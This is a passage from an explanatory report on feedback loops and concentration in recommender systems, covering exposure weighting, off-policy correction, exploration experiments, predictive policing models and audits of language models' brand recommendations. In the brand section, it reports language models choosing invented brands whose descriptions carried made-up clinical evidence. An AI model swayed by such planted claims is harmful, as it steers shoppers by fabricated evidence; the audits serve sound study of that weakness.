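MovieLens asked new users to rate 15 films before it personalised their recommendations, and the book site Goodreads asked for 20 books. In *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) used these early ratings as a sample not yet affected by the feedback loop. On MovieLens, the average rating jumped at the sixteenth film and then gradually declined. Pan, Cui and colleagues suspect this happened because the system recommended the films with the highest ratings first.

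If the feedback loop biases users' later ratings, a model trained on those ratings should predict the early ones better when the bias is corrected. Pan and colleagues trained models on each user's 16th to 45th ratings and gave more weight to films the user had been unlikely to encounter. They estimated that likelihood in several ways, one using fixed traits of the user and the film, and another also using the user's previous ratings, which the recommender would have responded to.

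| MovieLens users who joined in | Squared error, no correction | With fixed traits | With rating history as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.116 |
| 2006–2010 | 1.320 | 1.300 | 1.275 |
| 2007–2011 | 1.388 | 1.373 | 1.341 |

Rating history reduced the error by a further 1% to 2%. On Goodreads it changed the error by at most 0.6%, and Pan and colleagues write that all the methods performed almost the same. They attribute this to the weights, which varied so much that the added noise cancelled the benefit of removing bias.

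The small gain on MovieLens is consistent with a weak feedback loop but does not prove one. Someone who has just rated three westerns may look for a fourth without a recommendation, so rating history predicts people's own searches as well as the system's recommendations. The early ratings are also not a random sample, because people choose what to rate, and Pan and colleagues did not correct for that.

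### Randomised tests in shops and on streaming services

Withholding recommendations from randomly chosen customers removes many of these difficulties, because customers with and without recommendations face the same products and advertising. Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed such an experiment in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, with 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users at a large North American retailer. The retailer used collaborative filtering, which recommends products that similar customers have bought or viewed.

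Sales were more concentrated with recommendations than without them across a wide range of product categories. The effect was larger when the system learned from purchases than when it learned from views. Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but increased sales of popular products more. For example, if recommendations raised a niche product's sales from 100 to 110 and a hit's from 900 to 1,100, the niche product's share would fall from 10% to 9.1%. A recommender could therefore benefit a seller while reducing its market share.

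Lee and Hosanagar also found that individual customers could buy a wider variety of products while the market as a whole became more concentrated. Recommendations led similar people to the same new products. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers produced the same pattern.

In experiments, the same broad type of algorithm has both increased and reduced the diversity of sales. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two experiments by Matt and colleagues in an online music store, both with a control group that saw no recommendations. In the first, collaborative filtering, a bestseller list and random recommendations all increased diversity, while a recommender based on the music's content did not. In the follow-up, random recommendations again increased diversity, but collaborative filtering reduced it and the other recommenders had no effect.

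*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) compares estimated viewing under Netflix's current recommender with viewing under three alternatives. One of its measures is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all titles' shares.

| Alternative to Netflix's current recommender | Change in HHI | Change in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −0.7% | −2.5% |
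| Matrix factorisation | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Most popular titles | +42.5% | −0.1% |

The two measures diverge because the HHI depends mostly on the largest shares. Suppose ten hits have 5% of viewing each and 100 other titles have 0.5% each. If one hit rises to 14% and the other nine fall to 4%, the HHI rises by 33% but the Gini coefficient by only 2%. The estimates therefore suggest that the simpler recommenders would move viewing towards a few very large hits, with little effect on the rest of the catalogue.

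By either measure, Netflix's current system is almost as diverse as random recommendations. This is evidence against runaway feedback there, but it is not conclusive, because the estimates are for viewers whose tastes may already reflect years of recommendations. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports an effect of this kind from a field experiment with personalised recommendations on Spotify. They changed the diversity of what people streamed, and there were signs that they also affected streams from parts of the app outside the experiment. If so, a platform cannot assume that what people find for themselves is independent of what it has recommended.

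Like most of the simulations, these experiments do not separate runaway feedback from the immediate effect of showing recommendations. To separate the two, a platform would have to train a different recommender on each group's data, retrain some and leave others fixed, and see whether the difference in concentration grew. It would also need an independent measure of quality to tell whether the products that gained were better.

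### Patrols and arrests

In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, the crimes that officers discovered were enough to keep sending patrols back to the same area. Field trials of policing software have mostly not tested for this effect. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of a crime model adapted from earthquake prediction, like PredPol's, in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two in Kent, England. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, the software outperformed maps drawn up by human analysts and modestly reduced crime, but several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of another system in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

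In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used arrest data from the Los Angeles experiment to look for racial bias. They point out that earlier concerns rested partly on simulations and that nobody had studied the question with field data. CPO Magazine's *Does Predictive Policing Really Result in Biased Arrests?* reports that they found no statistically significant evidence of it. Brantingham and Mohler also worked on the 2015 trials, so this was not an independent check.

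The result counts against the claim that the software quickly made arrests in Los Angeles more biased than they already were. It does not settle whether patrols can produce records that lead to more patrols in the same areas, because the trial compared the software with a map made by an analyst who may have relied on the same records. Suppose an area has 50% of the crime, but skewed records lead both the software and the analyst to send it 62% of the patrols. The trial would show no difference between them, although both would exceed the area's share of crime by 12 percentage points.

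The ethnic mix of arrests is also a different outcome from the share of patrols each area receives. If two areas have similar populations, one could gain more and more patrols without the mix changing. Testing the simulations directly would require several years of patrol records from a system that keeps retraining, and a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers go. The simulations do not show how much a real system depends on officers' discoveries rather than residents' reports.

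### Asking a language model which brand to buy

The closest thing to a winner-takes-all result comes from language models that recommend products. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in English and Chinese. They gave the models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews, and differed only in name and a short neutral description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. Tests with USB cables and batteries, in which the real brands were Anker and Duracell, had the same result.

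But when an invented rival had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real brand in only 3% of head-to-head comparisons. Chu and Hou then varied one feature at a time to find out how small an advantage was enough for the rival to win.

| Advantage of the invented brand | How often it won with no advantage | How often it won with the smallest advantage tested |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 6% | 64% |
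| Lower price | 4% | 67% |
| More reviews | 4% | 80% |

They estimate from these figures that the invented brand would win half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars, although the smallest lead they tested was 0.1 stars. The average covers models that differed widely. With a 0.1-star lead, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with larger leads, its success with Claude levelled off at about 42%, so a better rating alone did not usually overcome a familiar name with that model.

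In another experiment, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while rating, price and reviews explained 82%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied the specifications. Among products of medium quality, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 and invented brands 5.6. In a market where most products have similar ratings and prices, brand would therefore explain much more of the variation.

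The rival did not have to be a better product. Chu and Hou kept all specifications equal and added authoritative claims, such as made-up clinical evidence, to the descriptions of some invented brands.

| Invented brands with such claims (out of nine) | How often the models chose the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 9 | 94% |

The models usually chose a brand if it was the only one with fake evidence, but when all nine brands had it, the evidence no longer distinguished them and the models went back to the familiar name. In tests where only some of the invented brands had fake evidence, the models never chose an invented brand without it.

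How a service selects candidates can matter even more than the model's preferences. Chu and Hou added a search step that passed on only the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. The real brand was never among them, and its share fell from 100% to zero. All these tests also compare a famous name with unknown ones. Preferring a brand that certainly exists may be sensible, and the tests do not measure how a famous brand would fare against a real but lesser-known one.

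In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) let six models name brands themselves. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt began "I am looking for a [category]" and asked for up to five brand names. They sent it to each model 40 times for each of five categories, with web search switched off.

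All 240 lists of cordless drills included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, leaving no room for Craftsman, Black+Decker or any other brand. Malthouse and colleagues report the same result for five cat food brands and five cruise lines, though the cruise result can only be approximate because Disney also appeared in a few lists. In each of these categories, the models therefore concentrated almost entirely on five brands rather than on one.

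The brands the models favored were not always the best known. The models recommended Viking far more prominently than Disney Cruise Line, which is better known by the measure the researchers used. The models also had information about some brands they left out at first. Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists when 20 requests gave more detail about a shopper's needs and budget, and in 81% when the prompts borrowed phrases from its own marketing. For L.L.Bean hiking jackets, also left out at first, the figures were 5% and 89%. A brand's exposure can thus depend on whether customers describe what they want in the brand's own terms.

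Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, put 250 questions about business software, consulting, financial technology, online shopping and health technology to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro. For 204 of the questions, at least one of the 50 brands studied appeared in 80% or more of the answers. Excluding the 55 questions that included a brand name, this was still true of at least 149 of the remaining 195. But the average Gini coefficient across an industry's ten brands was only 0.30, because answers often named several brands and different questions favoured different ones.

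### Do the recommendations return to the training data?

These three audits measure how concentrated the models' answers are, but they do not test for a feedback loop. A loop would require a model's recommendations to change what people buy, search for and write about, and the resulting text to influence a later model.

Żatuchin repeated the questions seven months later and found the brands in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This is weak evidence about feedback, because Żatuchin requested the same versions of the systems both times. Feedback through training data could appear only in later versions trained on newer text. It could appear sooner in systems that search the web when they answer, such as Perplexity's, because an article based on a model's recommendation might be among the search results the next day.

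Malthouse and colleagues found that a brand's prominence in the models' answers was most closely associated with how often people searched for it on Google. A feedback loop could produce this association, but so could ordinary popularity that affects both searches and training text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing brands that were equally popular before a model's release but that the model recommended at different rates. If the brands recommended more often then gained more online attention, and a later model recommended them even more, that would be evidence of a loop.

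### Quality, advertising and imitation

An option may lead because it is the best. The language model audits of real brands cannot rule this out, because neither compares the recommendations with independent tests of the products. DeWalt, for example, may top the lists of drills because it makes good drills. In the randomised experiments, both groups could buy the same products, so quality alone cannot explain a difference in concentration between the groups. But it may still explain which products gained from the recommendations.

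The influence of advertising is hard to rule out in ratings and sales logs. Malthouse and colleagues found that brands that spent more on advertising tended to be more prominent in the models' answers. Spending had almost no separate association with prominence once the analysis controlled for searches, news and online conversation. Advertising may still have had an effect, because if a campaign makes more people search for a brand, comparing only brands with similar search interest hides that effect.

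Imitation can concentrate choices without any learning algorithm, as it did in the unsorted version of the music market, where people could see download counts. Sinha and colleagues' method gave a higher score to the sorted version, where popularity had more influence, so the method does not distinguish imitation from the effect of a personalised recommender. The trends Zeng and colleagues reported could likewise reflect customers following one another through reviews and bestseller lists.

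None of these explanations rules out a feedback loop. An advertising campaign could give a product its first lead, and a recommender could then preserve that lead. If the loop matters, the lead should last longer after the campaign among customers who receive recommendations than among those who do not. This prediction assumes that each group's recommendations and popularity counts depend only on that group's behaviour.

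## Corrections and what they cost

A recommender can wrongly favour an option because it counts successes without accounting for how often each option was shown, because it has stopped offering the alternatives, or because its own recommendations inflate the recorded results. Each fault needs a different correction, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

| Fault | Correction | Main cost or limit |
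|---|---|---|
| Uneven exposure | Exposure weighting, which counts each result in inverse proportion to the chance that its option was offered | Very noisy estimates for options the system rarely offers |
| An option that gets no more offers | Exploration | Some users get worse recommendations |
| Inflated results | Comparing options under the same conditions | The system must sometimes give its best position to an option it rates lower |

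### Discarding some of the officer's records

Ensign and colleagues correct the patrol model by discarding some of the crimes the officer finds. When he finds a crime, he draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for that crime only if the two differ in colour. He therefore discards each incident with a probability equal to its area's share of his visits.

Let x be area A's share of the urn, and λ_A and λ_B the crime rates. An average day now adds x × λ_A × (1 − x) balls for A and (1 − x) × λ_B × x for B. Both expressions contain x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the current split, and the urn settles at that ratio. Here is the rule over 1,000 days with a 90 to 10 split and a crime rate of 10% in both areas:

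| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Incidents found | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of discarding each incident | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents kept | 9 | 9 |

If B's rate were 11%, the officer would find 11 incidents there and keep 9.9, which gives the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

The correction discards data. When visits are split 90 to 10 between two areas, the officer keeps only 18 of every 100 incidents found, and at 99 to 1 only two. The rule also applies only to new records, so an old imbalance fades slowly. Suppose two areas with equal crime rates of 10% start with 609 and 379 logged incidents, like the two busiest neighbourhoods in Oakland. The first area's share of the records is above 50%, and that excess halves once the total number of records has doubled. This takes about 20,000 visits, or more than 50 years at one visit a day. Without the correction, the excess would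 not shrink at all.

Residents report crime regardless of where the officer is, so their reports don't need to be discarded. If reports enter the urn with weight w and filtered discoveries with weight 1 − w, an average day adds [w + (1 − w)x(1 − x)] × λ for each area, which is again proportional to crime. Ensign and colleagues also raise the weight of reports from the area the officer did not visit. By this arithmetic, that step is unnecessary, and it moves the split between areas closer to even, by about 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points in their two Oakland comparisons.

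In their simulations, the corrected urns appeared to converge to the right shares of patrols, 56.7% and 61.0%, whether they used discoveries alone or also included reports. For PredPol, the researchers left the software unchanged and filtered its input. After each simulated patrol, they added the discoveries to the training data with a probability equal to the other area's share of the predicted crime. PredPol's allocations remained noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct shares instead of varying wildly.

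Ensign and colleagues expect the method to extend to more areas, but the rule needs changing first. If three equally safe areas get 80%, 10% and 10% of the visits, the officer finds 80, 10 and 10 incidents in 1,000 days and keeps 16, 9 and 9 of them under the current rule. To end up with equal numbers, he has to keep a share of each area's incidents that is inversely proportional to its visits, for example one in eight from the most visited area and all of them from the other two.

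### Weighting records instead of discarding them

A system can also keep every record and divide each one by the chance that the system would offer that option. In the 90 to 10 example, 90 / 0.9 and 10 / 0.1 both equal 100. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Ensign and colleagues describe their discarding rule as a version of it. If the chance of an offer never changes, weighting gives much the same result as dividing sales by showings, but it also works when the chance varies between users or over time.

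The estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy. If a product's true sales rate is q and the shop shows it to each of T visitors with probability p, the variance of the estimate is

(q/p − q²) / T.

With 10,000 visitors and a true rate of 10%, the typical error grows as follows:

| Chance of being shown | Average number of showings | Weight of each sale | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
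| 90% | 9,000 | 1.1 | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 point |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 10 points |

In the last row, two sales instead of one would raise the estimate to 20%. A shop that ranks thousands of rarely shown products this way will therefore often rank a lucky one first. If a product has no chance of being shown, as is true of any product the greedy rule has dropped, there are no records to weight.

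Subtracting a fixed baseline from every result before weighting it, and adding the baseline back at the end, removes some of the noise without changing the average. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the baseline that minimises the variance. In the shop, this is the product's own sales rate. If a product sells to 60% of those who see it and has a 1% chance of being shown to each of 10,000 visitors, the baseline cuts the typical error from 7.7 percentage points to 4.9. An ordinary average of 100 showings, the number expected here, has the same error, so the baseline removes the noise added by weighting but not the noise from having so few showings.

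### Off-policy correction at YouTube

Some recommenders learn by a method called REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each option in proportion to the reward it brought. If the data come from an older system, the options that system favoured appear more often and so get too many of these increases. Off-policy correction adjusts for the difference between the older system and the one being trained.

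Suppose there are ten items, and item i brings a reward of i. The older system offered item i with probability (11 − i)/55, so it offered the worst item 18% of the time and the best 2%. Without a correction, the new system's probabilities end up proportional to exposure times reward, or i × (11 − i). This product is 10 for items 1 and 10 and 30 for items 5 and 6, so the new system offers the middle items most often.

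One correction weights each record by one over the probability that the old system would show the item. This removes the effect of exposure, and the trained system recommends each item with probability proportional to its reward. The full off-policy correction instead weights each record by the item's probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. The weighted records then represent data the new system would have produced, so training maximises the average reward that system would earn.

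| Method | Probability of item i | Most likely item | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | (11 − i)/55 | 1 | 4 |
| No correction | i(11 − i)/220 | 5 and 6 | 5.5 |
| One over the old probability | i/55 | 10 | 7 |
| New probability over the old one | 100% for item 10 | 10 | 10 |

The uncorrected learner earns 5.5, the same as picking at random. The full correction finds the best item but offers nothing else, so it prevents a worse option from winning but does not reduce concentration. A platform that wants exposure in proportion to merit would prefer the result in the third row.

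Retraining would eventually fix the uncorrected learner in this example, because the recorded rewards are accurate and every item is still shown sometimes. If each new version learned only from the previous version's recommendations, the item most likely to be recommended would be 7 after the second round, 8 after the third and 10 from the seventh onwards.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, applied the method to YouTube, where the system chose among millions of videos and learned from the logs of several earlier recommenders. They also adapted the correction to recommending several videos at once. A video with a 50% chance of filling each of ten slots already appears in nearly every list, so raising its probability further has little effect. They report that the approach worked in simulations and in several live experiments.

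*Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) tested off-policy correction on records of clicks and purchases, with mixed results. The correction did not improve the standard measure of ranking quality, but that measure is higher when rankings agree with the logged choices, which reflect what the earlier system showed users. On a measure adjusted for exposure, the correction helped predict clicks but not purchases. The paper attributes the difference to the high variance of the correction's weights, which matters more for purchases because they are rare.

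### Correcting a whole session

The YouTube correction uses only the probabilities of the current recommendation. But when a music app plays songs in sequence, each choice affects the rest of the session, so an exact correction multiplies the ratios of new to old probability for all the remaining songs. The product can become very large or very small. Over ten songs, a ratio of 2 for each song gives a weight of 1,024, and a ratio of one half gives 1/1,024.

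*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) tested how many ratios to include, using a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. A song earned 1 point if the user liked it and up to 0.1 points depending on what fraction of it they heard, and later songs counted for less. Sessions under the old system averaged 0.586 points.

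| Number of ratios in each weight | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.631 |
| 15 | 0.630 |

About two thirds of the gain came from the first ratio. The researchers also capped the weights to limit the variance. They preferred a cap of 0.5, the lowest they tried. Raising the cap to 10 left the estimated reward at 0.631 but reduced the share of logged songs that the model ranked in its top 100 from 31% to 28%. But a cap of 0.5 removes much of the benefit for neglected songs. With a single ratio, a song that the new system plays ten times as often as the old system did gets the same weight as a song that it plays half as often.

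Matveev and colleagues did not run a live test, and their estimates depend heavily on the method. The figures above combine logged results with a model of how users would respond. With weighting alone, they estimated the same recommender's reward at 1.47, about two and a half times the old system's average. They attribute the discrepancy between the two estimates to capped weights and to errors in estimating the old system's probabilities.

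### Causal adjustment

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* applies exposure weighting to a recommender that keeps retraining. In the paper's model, past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the system's current estimates of what users like, so the correction only needs to weight each rating by one over the probability that the system, given its estimates at the time, would recommend that item to that user. The platform sets these probabilities and can record them, whereas Pan and colleagues had to estimate exposure from users' histories.

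Basic weighting requires every possible recommendation to have some chance at every step. Many systems break this condition by never recommending the same item to the same user twice. The paper's method, called CAFL, fills the gap with data from other times, under three assumptions:

- Recommending one item does not affect the ratings of other items or users at the same step.
- The rating a user would give an item when the system recommends it stays the same over time.
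- Every pair of user and item has some chance of a recommendation at some point.

The greedy rule breaks the last assumption, and the changes in taste that Jiang and colleagues modelled break the second.

In the simplest case, the system makes one recommendation per step and never repeats one. If there are N pairs of user and item, a rating from step s has the following weight at a later step t, where P is the probability of that recommendation when the system made it:

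N/(N − s) × [t − s + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/P].

When N = 100, s = 10 and t = 20, a system choosing at random among the 91 remaining pairs has P = 1/91, and the weight is 100. If all recommendations are random, every rating gets this weight, as it should. If the system had a 50% chance of making the recommendation, the weight falls to 13, and if it was one-tenth as likely to make it as a random system, the weight rises to 900.

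The researchers tested CAFL in two simulations, one modelled on Chaney and colleagues' and one based on MovieLens ratings. It predicted ratings more accurately than the same recommender without a correction, though usually less accurately than a version trained on ratings of randomly chosen items. In another simulation, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, they compared it with earlier corrections:

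| Correction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Less weight for popular items | 1.99 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 1.90 |
| CAFL | 1.82 |

Better predictions sometimes made users' recommendations more alike. CAFL reduced the overlap between them in the MovieLens simulation but increased it in the simulation modelled on that of Chaney and colleagues. Training on randomly chosen items, which removes the effect of feedback on the data, also increased the overlap in the second simulation, so feedback was not the cause of the similarity there.

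Correcting uneven exposure too far can also make recommendations worse. In *DPR*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) added evenly exposed data to a recommender's training data. Accuracy rose at first but fell once exposure was close to even, while the average popularity of the recommended items kept falling. They suggest that some uneven exposure is useful, for example when it reflects what is in fashion.

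They also argue that item counts from a single period understate how far exposure has drifted. In their model, each round multiplies an item's exposure by its relevance to users. If one item is twice as relevant as another and both start with equal exposure, it has twice the exposure after one round and 32 times as much after five. They therefore correct for the number of rounds.

### How exploration keeps options alive

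Weighting can only use records that exist, so the system must sometimes recommend options that do not look best. The simplest method is to show a few visitors a random option. Suppose a shop with 1,000 visitors a day has settled on product B, which 50% of those who see it buy. The shop now shows 1% of visitors either product A or B at random. A gets about five showings a day, so after 40 days the shop can usually detect a difference of ten percentage points. If A sells to 60%, switching to it brings in 100 more sales a day. If A sells to 40%, the shop loses an average of half a sale a day by showing it.

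Random showings work much less well in a large catalogue. With 10,000 products, the same ten showings a day would reach each product about once every 1,000 days. Other methods choose which options to explore. UCB1 gives options with little data a bonus that grows slowly while they aren't shown, so the system always returns to them eventually.

Thompson sampling, which offers each option with the probability that it is the best, can also show an option again after early bad luck. Suppose the shop knows that B sells to 50% of visitors, A has failed its only trial, and the shop initially considered all sales rates for A equally likely. The next visitor then has a 25% chance of seeing A, whereas the greedy rule would have dropped it. After five failures in a row, the chance is 1.6%. The shop therefore shows A less often as the evidence against it grows.

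### What exploration did on a large video platform

An ordinary experiment can miss much of the benefit of exploration. If half the users get exploratory recommendations and a new video turns out to be popular, the system learns this and recommends the video to the other half too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that such experiments often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one. At Google, they tried a different design on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided both the users and the videos into two groups, so that each group of users saw only its own videos. Each group got the same share of the videos as it had of the users, such as 5% of the videos for 5% of the users, because so few users could hardly explore the whole catalogue.

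One group kept the existing recommender, while the other had a few slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to these slots and had to compete with the rest. The researchers counted how many videos went on to pass various thresholds.

| Positive responses after leaving the reserved slots | Period | Increase in the number of videos |
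|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

The reserved slots therefore increased the number of both hits and modest successes. The difference between the groups grew over time because creators in the exploration group made more videos that found an audience.

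Su and colleagues take the similar increases at the higher thresholds as evidence that the additional videos were as good as the existing ones. This is only partly convincing, because a video could have succeeded partly through its head start. They did not count the responses it got in the reserved slots, but the recommender had still learned from those responses.

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by randomly removing part of the catalogue for some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users (estimated with a model that predicts survey answers) fell, and the loss grew over time. Within the range tested, the loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in videos that found an audience. They infer that adding such videos would increase satisfaction, but they tested only removal and acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

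They also tested a form of Thompson sampling in the existing ranking system. The system described each pair of user and video by a list of 128 numbers and added random variation to its prediction, with more variation for pairs unlike those in its data. In a six-week experiment with 0.3% of traffic in each group, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users increased. Exploration therefore need not make the system worse for users overall, even in the short run. The experiment divided the users into groups but not the videos, so it does not measure the benefit of a larger pool of successful videos.

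### Why the comparison has to be equal

Exposure weighting depends on the system measuring each offered option correctly. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if recorded crime does not follow true crime. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but officers log an incident on 15% of visits to one and 10% of visits to the other. The corrected urn then settles at 60% to 40%, because the correction removes only the effect of uneven visits.

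Exploration can fail for a similar reason. In the shop where every visitor sees both products, A sells to 50% of visitors and B to 55% when neither has the "recommended for you" badge. The badge adds ten points to either. Suppose the shop explores by giving B the badge for a random 10% of visitors and leaves it on A for the rest. Overall, A sells to 59% of visitors and B to 56%, so if the shop compares these overall figures, it would still conclude that A is better. B's overall figure exceeds A's only if B has the badge for more than a quarter of visitors.

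The shop can use the same data to decide which product to recommend if it compares A with the badge to B with the badge, even though the badge inflates both figures. Causal adjustment also estimates how people respond when the system recommends an item, so it can identify the better product but will overstate both products' true values. To measure those values, the shop needs results without the badge.

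Unequal positions cause the same problem. If a news site tries out new articles only in second place, where fewer readers look, more trials there only give a more precise estimate of a click rate that is too low. The site has to divide that rate by the share of readers who look at second place, if it knows that share, or put the new article first for some randomly chosen readers.
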